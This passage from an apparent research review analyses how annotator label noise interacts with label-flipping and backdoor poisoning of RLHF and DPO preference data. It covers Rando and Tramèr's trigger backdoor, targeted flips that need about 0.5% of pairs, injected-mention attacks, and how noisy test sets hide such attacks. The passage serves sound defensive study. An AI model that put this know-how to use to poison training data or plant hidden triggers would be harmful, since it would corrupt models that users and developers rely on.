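When a model learns from many labels at once, right and wrong labels pull against each other, and what remains is the surplus of right ones. As a share of the dataset, this surplus is (1 − ε) − ε, or 1 − 2ε, which we can call the signal. Study A starts with 9,400 right labels and 600 wrong ones, a surplus of 8,800 and a signal of 0.88. Study B starts with a surplus of 2,600 and a signal of 0.26. Putting the combined error rate into the same expression gives

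1 − 2ε' = (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2p)

A flip rate of 5% therefore multiplies the surplus by 0.9, whatever ε was. The surplus falls from 8,800 to 7,920 in study A and from 2,600 to 2,340 in study B. Existing noise makes the absolute loss from random flips smaller but leaves the proportional loss unchanged.

The same shrinkage applies to every pair separately. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that random flips move the preference probability that DPO ideally learns for a pair towards one half, by 2p × |η − ½| in the notation used here. With p at 5%, a pair on which 95% of annotators agree moves from 0.95 to 0.905, while a near-tie moves from 0.55 to 0.545. If the flip rate is below 50%, no pair crosses one half, so a model with unlimited data would still rank every pair correctly. The harm comes from limited data, in which a weaker signal is harder to detect.

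The loss of exactly a tenth holds for label counts, but not for every measure of a trained model. Reward models and DPO learn score gaps, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) point out in *Provably Robust DPO* that noise distorts these gaps. If every pair in study A had the same error rate, the best-fitting score gap would fall from 2.75 to 2.15, a loss of 22%. In study B it would fall from 0.53 to 0.48, a loss of 10%. A study that reports average score gaps could therefore show about twice the proportional damage in the cleaner dataset, even though the label signal shrank by a tenth in both.

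### How many more pairs a model needs

The number of pairs needed to learn the same preferences grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The square arises because random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If the signal halves, the random variation must also halve to keep their ratio the same, which takes four times as many labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive this factor for a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate. The table shows the factor for three values of ε, before and after 5% of the labels are flipped. The last two columns give the number of pairs needed for each pair that would be enough with error-free labels.

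| ε before flips | ε' after flips | Signal before | Signal after | Pairs needed before | Pairs needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.104 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.37 | 0.383 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 14.8 | 18.3 |

In every row, the flips raise the number of pairs needed by 23%, because 1/0.9² is about 1.23. Studies A and B would each have to collect about 2,350 more pairs of the same poisoned quality to offset the flips. The flips reduce A's dataset from the equivalent of about 7,740 error-free pairs to 6,270, and B's, which was already small by this measure, from about 680 to 550.

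The figures for ε = 0.37 are probably too pessimistic for HH-RLHF. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that labels first vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and that some are then flipped at random. Their flip rate covers only those random flips, whereas 0.37 includes every disagreement with Anthropic's researchers, even honest differences over responses of nearly equal quality.

In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2 large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier both labeled the pairs and judged the results. They kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed, so this dataset did start without errors. They then flipped 40% of the labels, which cut the signal to 0.20, and the average reward fell from 0.99 to 0.88 under ordinary DPO and from 0.99 to 0.78 under PPO. On the higher estimate of ε, HH-RLHF has a signal of 0.26 as released, not much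 higher than in this experiment's high-noise condition.

The formulas describe how a flip changes the labels, but the resulting loss in model quality also depends on how the model is trained. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 10-percentage-point increase in noise can reduce DPO's win rate by 30%. Their own training method, which gives less weight to doubtful labels and filters some out, lost at most 4% with 40% of labels flipped.

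### Errors cluster in near-ties

So far, every pair has had the same chance of carrying a wrong label. In practice the chance varies, which researchers call instance-dependent noise. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair x its own error probability ε_x and write the chance of observing a preference for the first response as

η_observed = (1 − ε_x)η + ε_x(1 − η)

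Pan and colleagues estimate ε_x from the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is to a language model, and the margin between them. They also argue that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more errors.

Several small findings suggest that labels are least stable when the two responses are nearly tied. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days. They chose the same response in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where their first preference had been slight, and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). The difference is in the expected direction, but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

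*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger test on HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the same series as HelpSteer2. It sets aside one annotator's judgement and keeps only the pairs on which all the others agree. The remaining annotator sided with the others 3.65 percentage points more often when their preference was strong than when it was weak. The gap is modest, partly because requiring the others to agree removes the most contested pairs. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) finds the same pattern in comparisons of whole systems. Annotators agreed with each other much more when comparing three systems of clearly different quality than when comparing six, several of which were similar.

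Uneven noise does not affect the combined error rate as long as the flips are random, because the formula can simply use the average ε. It matters when the flips favour some pairs over others. The general version is

ε' = ε + p(1 − 2ε_F)

where ε_F is the error rate among the pairs the experimenter flips.

Under the extreme split described earlier, study B has 2,600 clear pairs and 7,400 coin tosses. Flipping 500 coin tosses adds no errors on average, so the signal stays at 0.26. Flipping 500 clear pairs adds 500 errors, which raises ε' to 42% and lowers the signal to 0.16, a loss of 38%. Flipping 500 pairs at random lowers the signal by 10%. The reported flip rate would be 5% in all three experiments.

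The choice of which pairs to flip matters less in a cleaner dataset. With the same kind of split, study A would have 8,800 clear pairs, and flipping only those would reduce the signal by 11%, barely more than flipping at random.

Choosing pairs in this way requires sorting them first. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes a method that trains ten reward models on the same data in different random orders, then averages each pair's score gap between the labelled winner and loser across the models. A strongly negative average suggests a wrong label, an average near zero suggests a near-tie, and a strongly positive average suggests a clear pair. The sorting is imperfect because reward models can give a large score gap to pairs that people disagree on.

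Targeting clear pairs made little difference to Rando and Tramèr's backdoor attack, probably because the trigger distinguishes the poisoned prompts from the others, so few correct labels counteract the flipped ones.

### The cost of changing η

Counting flips treats every reversal as equal. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, propose a measure that takes account of existing disagreement. They define the cost of an attack as the total change in label probability over all pairs:

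cost = Σ |η − η_attacked|

Suppose 20 annotators label each pair. If 11 of them prefer the first response, η is 0.55, and an attacker can reverse the majority by changing two labels, which lowers η by 0.10 to 0.45. If 19 prefer the first response, the attacker has to change ten labels to reach 0.45, lowering η by 0.50. Existing disagreement therefore reduces the number of labels an attacker has to change to reverse the majority.

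The near-tie is easier to reverse, and reversing it does less harm. If the model switches to the second response, the share of annotators who like its choice falls from 55% to 45% for the near-tie, but from 95% to 5% for the clear pair. Reversing the clear pair takes five times as much poisoning and lowers that share by nine times as much. Reward model accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts each reversal as one incorrect pair.

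Kusaka and colleagues test their method on synthetic data in which every pair starts with a unanimous preference for the first response. Reversing any majority then means moving η from 1 to below 0.5, so there are no near-ties that a few flips could reverse. Their synthetic results are useful for comparing attacks, but they don't show how many flips an attack would need on data whose annotators already disagree. They also run experiments on HH-RLHF, but it has only one label per pair, so a near-tie looks as unanimous as a clear preference.

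Even in a dataset with one label per pair, near-ties require fewer flips on average than clear preferences. An attacker who wants the label to favour the second response must flip it in 55% of cases for a 0.55 pair and 95% of cases for a 0.95 pair, because the label already favours the second response in the remaining 45% and 5%.

### What one flip does to training

The change in η describes the data, so to see how a flip affects the model, we need the gradient, which is the direction and strength with which each pair pushes the model's parameters during training. A log-linear model scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights. Yang and colleagues show that in log-linear DPO, a flip changes the gradient by a fixed amount.

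Let v be the features of the labelled winner minus those of the labelled loser, and let z be the score gap by which the model currently favours that winner. The label pushes the weights in the direction of v with strength β(1 − σ(z)). If someone flips it, the pair pushes in the opposite direction with strength βσ(z). The total change is

β(1 − σ(z))v + βσ(z)v = βv

The size of the change caused by a flip doesn't depend on the score gap. If the model is undecided, the original label pushes it toward the winner with strength 0.5β, and the flipped label pushes it the other way with strength 0.5β. If the model already favours the winner by 3, the original label pushes with a strength of only 0.05β because there is little left to learn, while the flipped label pushes the other way with 0.95β. The total change is β in each case.

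An annotator's mistake and an attacker's flip on the same pair therefore have exactly the same effect on training. If an attacker flips a mistaken label, the flip exactly cancels the mistake's effect. The size of the change, β times the length of v, depends only on the two responses. Anyone can calculate it before training, and Yang and colleagues' defence removes the pairs with the largest values. The size is the same whichever response the label favours, so it cannot be used to tell whether a label is right, mistaken or planted.

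η does not appear in βv at all. Reversing one label on a near-tie pushes the weights as hard as reversing one on a clear pair with the same difference in features. Near-ties do little harm under *random* flips because the observed labels on them point both ways, so flips on them push in both directions. An attacker who only makes flips in one direction gets the full push from every near-tie.

### Why scattered errors cancel and targeted flips add up

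Suppose an attacker wants the model to prefer longer responses. Each flip pushes the model towards longer responses if the original label favoured the shorter one, and towards shorter responses otherwise. Assume every push is equally strong. If 500 random flips are unrelated to length, about half push each way, with a typical imbalance of √500, or about 22. If the attacker flips only pairs in which the shorter response won, all 500 push towards longer responses.

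Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, the combined push of K flips in unrelated directions is at most √K times the largest single push, while K flips in the same direction can reach K times that push. If every pair of the 500 flips shared even a tenth of their direction, the combined push would be about 160 times a single push, seven times as large as with no overlap.

The effects of random flips on features unrelated to quality, such as length in this example, cancel out. Their effect on quality does not, because every flip of a correct label favors the worse response, and this accounts for the lost tenth of the signal.

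The same rule applies to the existing errors. If study B's 3,700 errors are unrelated to length, the typical imbalance between those favouring longer and shorter responses is about 61. That is far below the attacker's 500, so the errors would do little to offset a targeted attack, even though they outnumber the planted flips by seven to one. But if 60% of them favoured the longer response, the imbalance towards length would be 740, more than the attack adds. A bias that annotators share, such as the crowdworkers' liking for links that did not work, accumulates in the same way as an attack.

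The combined error rate can badly understate the effect of a targeted attack. If 185 of the 500 flips in study B correct a wrong label, they lower the combined error rate, but each still pushes the model towards longer responses as much as any of the other 315. An attacker could leave ε' unchanged and still get the full effect on length.

In synthetic experiments, Kusaka and colleagues took two attacks, one that flipped labels at random and one that aimed to raise a particular feature, and looked for a smaller set of changes that would produce nearly the same reward model. As the dataset grew, this reduction in changes grew faster for the random attack, as one would expect if many random flips cancel each other and a smaller set can reproduce the remaining effect.

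Existing noise may magnify a targeted attack. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies labels that are both flipped at random, to protect annotators' privacy, and corrupted by an adversary. When the random flips come first, as existing errors do in a public dataset, the adversary's contribution to the paper's error bound is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε), which would be 1.1 in study A and 3.8 in study B. The factor disappears if the adversary acts first.

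The factor arises because their training method uses the known rate of random flips to enlarge each label's influence and restore the lost signal. The adversary's labels cannot be distinguished from the others, so their influence is enlarged too. The results are upper bounds on the damage for linear models, so they don't predict that B will suffer over three times as much, but Zhou and colleagues found the same difference between the two orders in experiments with GPT-2 large. The rule that existing noise leaves proportional damage unchanged should therefore be used only for random flips.

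### Where the calculation stops holding

The push βv is constant only if the features stay fixed. They do when developers train only a final scoring layer on top of a frozen network, and Yang and colleagues show that a linear reward model behaves in the same way. Training normally changes the whole network, including the features. A flip's effect on the gradient can still be calculated exactly at any given step, but it differs from one step to the next, so two flips that cancel early in training may not cancel later.

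The estimate of how many more pairs are needed also becomes less reliable. For log-linear models, Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, provided the pairs cover the features well. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that grows with the noise and does not shrink with more data. More data might still offset the noise in that case, but the bound does not guarantee it.

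Cancellation also requires many pairs to share the same features. If a model has as many adjustable features as there are pairs, it can respond to each label separately. Kusaka and colleagues could not reduce the number of flips in an attack on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the models had more features than training pairs, because no smaller set of flips had the same effect.

Large networks can also memorise individual labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues describe how networks commonly learn patterns that hold across many examples first and fit the noisy examples later. The DPO loss encourages this memorisation because, as Liang and colleagues point out, it gives more weight to labels that contradict the model's ranking. Suppose that after the flips in study A, the model has learnt to score the better response 3 higher in every pair. Each correct label then has a weight of 0.05 and each wrong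 one 0.95, so the 1,040 wrong labels supply about 70% of the total weight.

In a simple model that has to use one score gap for all pairs, this pressure narrows the gap to 2.15, where the two sides balance. A large network can instead keep the gap on most pairs and learn the wrong labels one by one from the particular wording of each response. Each further epoch, or pass through the data, gives it another chance to do so, and Kusaka and colleagues' DPO runs used three. If it does, the surplus of right over wrong labels no longer describes what the model has learnt.

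Experimenters who used random flips can check for this by looking at how the trained model ranks the flipped pairs. If the errors are averaging out, the model's rankings should match the original labels on those pairs about as often as they do on held-out pairs. If they match much less often, the model has memorised some of the flipped labels, and neither ε' nor 1 − 2ε' is a reliable guide to the damage.

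## Reading a weak result: how existing noise hides an attack

Held-out test labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, so a small drop in reward model accuracy may mean either that the attack had little effect or that the test was too noisy to detect its effect.

### How noisy test labels shrink a loss

Let a be the reward model's true accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks the same way as the reference judgement. It agrees with a test label when both are right or both are wrong. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors,

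measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + a(1 − 2ε)

With ε at 25%, a reward model that is right on 95% of pairs scores only 72.5% on the test, and a perfect one would score 75%. Each point of true accuracy raises the test score by 1 − 2ε points, or half a point here. An attack that cuts true accuracy from 95% to 85% therefore lowers the test score from 72.5% to 67.5%.

| ε in the test labels | Score of a perfect reward model | Score of a model right on 95% of pairs | How a true loss of 10 points appears |
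|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 89.6% | 8.8 points |
| 0.25 | 75% | 72.5% | 5.0 points |
| 0.37 | 63% | 61.7% | 2.6 points |

Measured accuracy fell by three points in study A and by half a point in study B. Dividing each drop by that study's 1 − 2ε gives true losses of about 3.4 and 1.9 points. The attack still did more damage in A, but less than twice as much, compared with six times as much in the raw figures.

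Existing noise reduces the measured effect of random flips by the same factor in training and again in testing. When ε is 25%, each random flip adds only half a wrong label on average, and the test shows only half of any accuracy the model lost.

*TPO* (2026), which proposes a more robust form of DPO, flips training labels "while keeping the test set clean". This stops the flips from distorting the measurement, but errors already in a public test set can still distort it.

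The formula also assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the label errors, which is often false because reward models learn their annotators' habits. If every mistake by the 95% model fell on a mislabeled pair, the model would score 80% instead of 72.5%. Such correlated errors are how several reward models have exceeded the 63% ceiling that an ε of 37% would imply for HH-RLHF.

Tastes that annotators share can hide an attack completely. Suppose annotators overrate long answers and an attacker pushes the reward model towards them too. When the attack makes the model choose a longer and worse response, the test label will often agree, so measured accuracy may stay level or even rise. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack aimed at length, which made models' responses noticeably longer with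 little damage to their alignment on other prompts. An experimenter would have to measure length to notice the attack.

### Rando and Tramèr's backdoor

The most influential weak result is Rando and Tramèr's backdoor attack, which reached the finished chat model only when they poisoned about 5% of the data. They tested poisoning rates between 0.5% and 10% on the harmless part of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 pairs, each labeled by one annotator. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the preferred responses, added a scoring layer to make reward models, and then ran PPO.

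Each reward model was tested on about 2,200 held-out pairs, with and without the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned 7B models scored between 74.0% and 74.6%, slightly better than the unpoisoned model's 73.1%. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack, even with a tenth of the training pairs poisoned.

Accuracy fell sharply with the trigger. The "reversal" columns below are calculated from Rando and Tramèr's accuracy figures and do not appear in their paper.

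| Share poisoned | 7B accuracy with trigger | 7B reversal | 13B accuracy with trigger | 13B reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 0% | 76.3% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 66% | 45.1% | 59% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 67% | 42.0% | 65% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 75% | 29.5% | 89% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 92% | 31.4% | 85% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 97% | 28.7% | 90% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 99% | 28.4% | 91% |

A reader who expects a complete attack to push accuracy to 0% would think that 42.5% leaves a long way to go. But the unpoisoned 7B model agreed with 73.3% of the labels and disagreed with the other 26.7%. If the trigger reversed every one of its rankings, those two groups would swap places and accuracy would be 26.7%. The attack can therefore move the score by at most 46.6 points, and the reversal is the share of that distance it has covered:

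reversal = (73.3 − accuracy with trigger) / (73.3 − 26.7)

At 0.5% poisoning, the attack had already covered about two-thirds of the distance, and at 5% nearly all of it.

Label noise and model error together determine the floor. The floor would be 26.7% if the reward model were perfect and ε were 26.7%, if the labels were perfect and the model were right on 73.3% of pairs, or if ε were 20% and the model were right on about 89% of pairs. Experimenters can use the rescaling without knowing which of these is true, so they don't need an estimate of ε.

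The measure assumes that the trigger is equally likely to reverse rankings that matched the label and rankings that didn't. Rando and Tramèr found that the reversed pairs included those on which the model had been most confident. Confident rankings match the label more often than others, so the measure may overstate how many of all the rankings reversed at the lower poisoning rates.

Rescaling also changes the comparison between model sizes. At 10% poisoning the two models have almost the same raw accuracy, but the 13B model started higher and has a lower floor, 23.7%, so its reversal is less complete. This gap is small enough that it could come from variation between runs, and Rando and Tramèr see no clear sign that size matters.

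For the chat models, they generated responses to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, then used an unpoisoned reward model to score how harmful the responses were. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared when they poisoned 5% of the pairs. One sample prompt was a request for help framing a mayor for a crime. With the trigger added, the 13B model refused when 4% of the data was poisoned and complied at 5%.

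The judge in this test was unreliable at detecting non-answers because it was trained on HH-RLHF's labels, which often favour a response that is harmless only because the model failed to answer. Rando and Tramèr report that average scores on prompts without the trigger held steady as poisoning increased. But in several of their printed samples, the models trained on 10% poisoned data answer such prompts with only three dots. Poisoning may not be the cause, since Rando and Tramèr describe PPO as brittle and even their unpoisoned models sometimes replied "Sorry, what?" Either way, the average scores don't reflect failures that would make the assistant seem broken to a user.

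### Does disagreement protect the model?

With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model was two-thirds reversed, but the chat model still behaved safely. Rando and Tramèr hypothesize that RLHF has to tolerate noisy labels because annotators agree so little, and that this tolerance may also protect it from poisoned labels.

Existing noise weakens a simulated attack. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the experiment reversed about 2,130 labels without checking whether they were right. If ε is 25%, about 1,600 of those pairs trained the model to prefer the more harmful response after the trigger, and about 530 trained it to prefer the less harmful one. A real malicious annotator would read both responses and always mark the more harmful one as preferred. They would need only about 1,060 pairs, or 2.5% of the data, to produce the same surplus of harmful preferences.

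Rando and Tramèr's oracle attack used the clearest pairs, as picked by an unpoisoned reward model. These pairs should include few wrong labels and few near-ties. If noise was weakening the attack, the oracle version should have needed much less poisoned data.

| Share poisoned | 7B accuracy with trigger, random pairs | 7B accuracy with trigger, clearest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% |
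| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so choosing the clearest pairs weakened the attack at 0.5%, hardly changed it at 1% and strengthened it a lot at 3%. Even the result at 3% is doubtful, because the 13B model reached 29.5% at that rate with random pairs, so the 7B model's 38.2% may have been an unusually weak run. The oracle attack therefore gives the hypothesis little support, though it isn't a perfect test. The reward model that chose the pairs had learnt from the same noisy labels, and a set of extreme examples may teach the model less about ordinary ones.

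The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain where the resilience appears. Poisoning at 0.5% misled the reward model, which learns directly from human labels, but PPO resisted, even though it doesn't use those labels. If tolerance of disagreement protects the chat model, it must do so indirectly, through the reward model's scores. Noisy labels narrow the gaps between scores, so a lightly poisoned reward model may score the harmful response only slightly higher, and PPO would then reinforce that response only weakly. This would fit the paper's observation that reward models became more confident in their reversed rankings as the poisoning rate rose.

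The length of training matters too. At 3% poisoning, the backdoor failed after one epoch of PPO but succeeded after two on the same noisy data, so label noise does not reliably protect against poisoning below 5%.

Training the chat model for two epochs at 3% presents prompts with the trigger about 2,550 times, compared with about 2,130 for one epoch at 5%. The backdoor was still weaker than at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used in training. A likely reason is that the reward model was more strongly reversed at 5%. But a longer run also gives a small score gap more time to have an effect, so the result is compatible with noise having narrowed the gaps.

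An attack on a single topic, murder, also succeeded at 3% but had limited effect on other topics. This again shows that the threshold depends on the attacker's goal.

None of these runs can settle the question, because they all started from the same labels. Researchers would have to repeat the attack on data with different levels of existing noise while keeping everything else the same. The evidence so far shows that PPO training can fail to pass on a backdoor that the reward model has largely learnt, but not that annotator disagreement is the reason.

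### Why accuracy survives so many random flips

Random flips without a trigger can look harmless even when there are many more of them. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and two other datasets, then trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs, and all of them kept at least 93% on UltraFeedback.

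These percentages make the results look better than they are, because random guessing already scores 50%. If a reward model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of that would leave it at about 55%, with only about a quarter of its original advantage over guessing. The 79% is from the base Llama 2 7B model on HH-RLHF. The chat version kept 93%, possibly because its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

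Accuracy still fell less than so many wrong labels might suggest, because random flips weaken each pair's majority without reversing it. If 95% of annotators prefer the first response, flipping 30% of labels lowers the observed share to 68% and the best-fitting score gap from 2.94 to 0.75, but the first response still scores higher. For a near-tie, where 55% prefer the first response, the share falls to 52% and the gap from 0.20 to 0.08. A small estimation error could then reverse the ranking, so near-ties should account for much of the lost accuracy.

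Shen and colleagues saw this shrinkage in the models' predictions. As they flipped more labels, the probability the models gave the labelled winner moved towards 0.5. They conclude that label noise mainly makes reward models less certain and seldom reverses their predictions.

A second metric, calibration error, even seemed to improve on UltraFeedback, falling from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped. Calibration error measures how closely a model's confidence matches its success rate. A model that is 80% confident should be right 80% of the time. To calculate the error, researchers group predictions by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were correct, and average the differences.

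The flips probably lowered calibration error because the original model was overconfident and they pulled its predictions back towards 0.5. Shen and colleagues point out that a trivial predictor can achieve zero calibration error by always predicting the average label. They present each pair in both orders, so the first response wins exactly half the time, and a model that always predicts 50% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for training. Lower calibration error after an attack is therefore no evidence that the reward model works well.

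### Measures that show more

The size of the score gap is the simplest measure to report alongside accuracy. In the example above, the gap fell by about three-quarters while the ranking stayed the same. The training loss, calculated on held-out pairs, also reflects confidence. For pairs on which 95% of annotators agree, the shift from a 95% to a 68% prediction raises the average loss from 0.20 to 0.42. The loss can still mislead, because a few flips may lower it for a model that starts out overconfident, for the same reason that they improve the model's calibration.

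Whether smaller gaps harm the language model is a separate question. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that PPO-style training is slow when reward variance is low, however accurate the reward model is. Reward variance measures how much the scores differ among the responses a language model is likely to write to a given prompt. The minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that minimum.

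To test this, they relabelled UltraFeedback with the reward model ArmoRM and treated its scores as the truth, so by definition the labels had no errors. They then made a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses similar scores. It improved a 2.8-billion-parameter language model more slowly than less accurate reward models did, even though the best of those ranked only 66% of the language model's own responses correctly. Across the few reward models they compared, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses.

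Flips that narrow the score gaps could therefore slow PPO without lowering accuracy. But Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before training. If random flips narrowed every gap by the same proportion, rescaling would undo this. The slowdown would remain only if flips narrowed some gaps more than others, or if developers did not rescale the scores.

The same experiment shows another weakness of held-out accuracy. One reward model agreed with 76% of the labels on UltraFeedback's own responses but only 59% on responses from the language model it was supposed to train. PPO uses the reward model to score the language model's responses, so a poisoning study that tests only on the dataset's responses could miss damage to that scoring.

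Measuring the finished language model is more direct. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used one large reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. The labels therefore started with no errors relative to the judge, and noisy test labels did not affect the measurement. The researchers then added errors at rates up to 50%, trained small language models with DPO, and counted how often the trained model's responses beat those of the model it started from.

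Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45% noise. So when the labels start out accurate, a small share of random flips does little harm, and a weak result doesn't necessarily mean that existing noise is masking an attack's effect.

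In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) found the same for random flips, using a test with more reliable labels. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The unpoisoned models scored 92% and 95% on safety, which leaves room for few label errors in the test. Randomly flipping up to 5% of the training labels changed those scores by less than one point.

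Targeted flips gave a very different result. Shi and colleagues identified features inside the reward model that respond to safe or harmful content, then flipped the pairs that reinforced safety most strongly. Flipping 0.5% of the labels this way lowered the two models' safety scores by 9 and 8 points. On test labels with an ε of 25%, those losses would have appeared as only 4 or 5 points.

Their results for ordinary chat were almost the reverse. Random flips at 5% lowered chat accuracy by about 5 points, while the safety-targeted flips left it slightly higher. Readers would have missed the damage from random flips if the study had reported only safety, and the targeted attack if it had reported only chat.

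### Has the 5% threshold held?

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) repeated the backdoor attack on the same harmless part of HH-RLHF, but used DPO instead of a reward model and PPO. GPT-4 rated how harmful the responses were from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for Llama 2 7B after three epochs.

| Share poisoned | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
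|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| 0.5% | 2.06 | 2.61 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| 4% | 3.18 | 4.10 |
| 5% | 3.20 | 4.01 |

With random pairs, the attack again needed to poison about 4% to 5% of the data, which is a reason to doubt that PPO alone explains the threshold. More training helped here too, raising the rating at 4% poisoning from 2.45 after two epochs to 3.48 after four.

The threshold did not hold when Pathmanathan and colleagues chose which pairs to flip instead of flipping them at random. They trained a model on the unpoisoned data, then flipped the pairs in which it favoured the labelled winner most strongly. After five epochs, flipping 0.5% of the data this way (about 210 pairs) produced a rating of 3.42, almost the same as flipping 4% at random (about 1,700 pairs).

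Selection of this kind avoids near-ties and labels that are already wrong, so existing noise may explain part of the advantage, but probably not all of it. If ε is 25%, avoiding wrong labels would double the surplus from each flip, which is well short of an eightfold advantage. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 also had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which suggests that the pairs suited a particular model and were not simply the best-labelled ones. That evidence is weak, though, because the dataset may contain thousands of clear pairs, and the selection for each model could have drawn different ones.

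Without a trigger, the attack needed far more flips. On Mistral 7B, flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, which leaves no signal in the labels.

Other studies make it doubtful that there is a single threshold. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, the benchmark *PoisonBench* (2024) found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the effect, so each doubling of the share increases the effect by about the same amount. If that holds generally, 5% is only where the effect became large enough for one test to detect.

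A higher poisoning rate doesn't guarantee success either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained models on HH-RLHF with DPO for one epoch, with 10% of the pairs poisoned to make the models criticise AI whenever the topic came up. The models learnt to give the poisoned response a higher probability than its alternative, but this carried over only partly into what they wrote. One explanation the paper offers is that DPO rewards a relative preference and need not make the poisoned response likely in absolute terms. As in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the models learnt the preference before they showed the behaviour, but this experiment didn't use PPO.

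These DPO studies used HH-RLHF, so they share its noise. Shi and colleagues had cleaner data, but they stopped at the reward model and did not use a trigger. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows a triggered attack from the reward model into PPO and uses the same poisoned data in both stages. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the prompts are reused in both stages, and they called this assumption crucial because PPO then trains on prompts that contain the trigger.

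Rando and Tramèr asked for tests on larger models and higher-quality data. The 5% figure has roughly held for randomly chosen pairs in the harmless part of HH-RLHF, but not for selected pairs under DPO. The threshold for the full attack on less noisy labels is still unknown. It could be lower, since fewer of the flips would land on labels that were already wrong.

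## Reading a strong result: how existing noise inflates an attack

Existing noise can also make an attack look stronger than it would on better data. The planted pairs may all agree with one another where ordinary labels conflict. The unpoisoned model may already behave as the attacker wants, or the existing labels may already favour that behaviour. Near-ties may need few flips to overturn. Published experiments demonstrate inflation only where the unpoisoned model already showed the target behaviour. The other explanations are plausible, though most of the evidence on near-ties suggests the opposite.

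### Planted pairs that all agree

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a chosen tone. They had a language model rewrite preferred replies to include the mention, then injected the results into HH-RLHF and SHP. They added 2,000 pairs, or 4.6%, to the helpful part of HH-RLHF, which has about 44,000. In half of these, they paired a rewritten reply with an ordinary rejected one and always marked the rewritten reply as preferred. The other half taught the model to avoid mentions in the opposite tone.

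If ε is 25%, 33,000 of the 44,000 ordinary labels are right and 11,000 are wrong, so right labels outnumber wrong ones by only 22,000. The injected pairs are all labeled as the attacker intends, so their number is 9% of that margin, twice what it would be in error-free data.

Noise also narrows the score gaps that the injected pairs have to overcome. Suppose these pairs teach the reward model to add 2 to the score of any reply that mentions Coca Cola. If each pair has a 6% chance of being mislabeled, the best-fitting gap between a better and a worse reply is 2.75, so the better reply still scores higher even if only the worse one mentions Coca Cola. If the chance is 25%, the gap is only 1.10, and the worse reply scores higher.

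The table shows how often the reward model scored an injected reply higher than the original preferred reply, and how often it scored the wanted tone higher than the opposite tone. Each figure is an average over six targets and both tones.

| Dataset | Injected pairs | Share of data | Injected reply beats original | Wanted tone beats opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | None | 0% | 22.2% | 49.7% |
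| HH-RLHF | 1,000 | 2.3% | 86.2% | 57.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 2,000 | 4.6% | 87.8% | 91.9% |
| SHP | None | 0% | 64.7% | 49.3% |
| SHP | 2,000 | 0.6% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| SHP | 3,500 | 1.0% | 89.8% | 91.7% |

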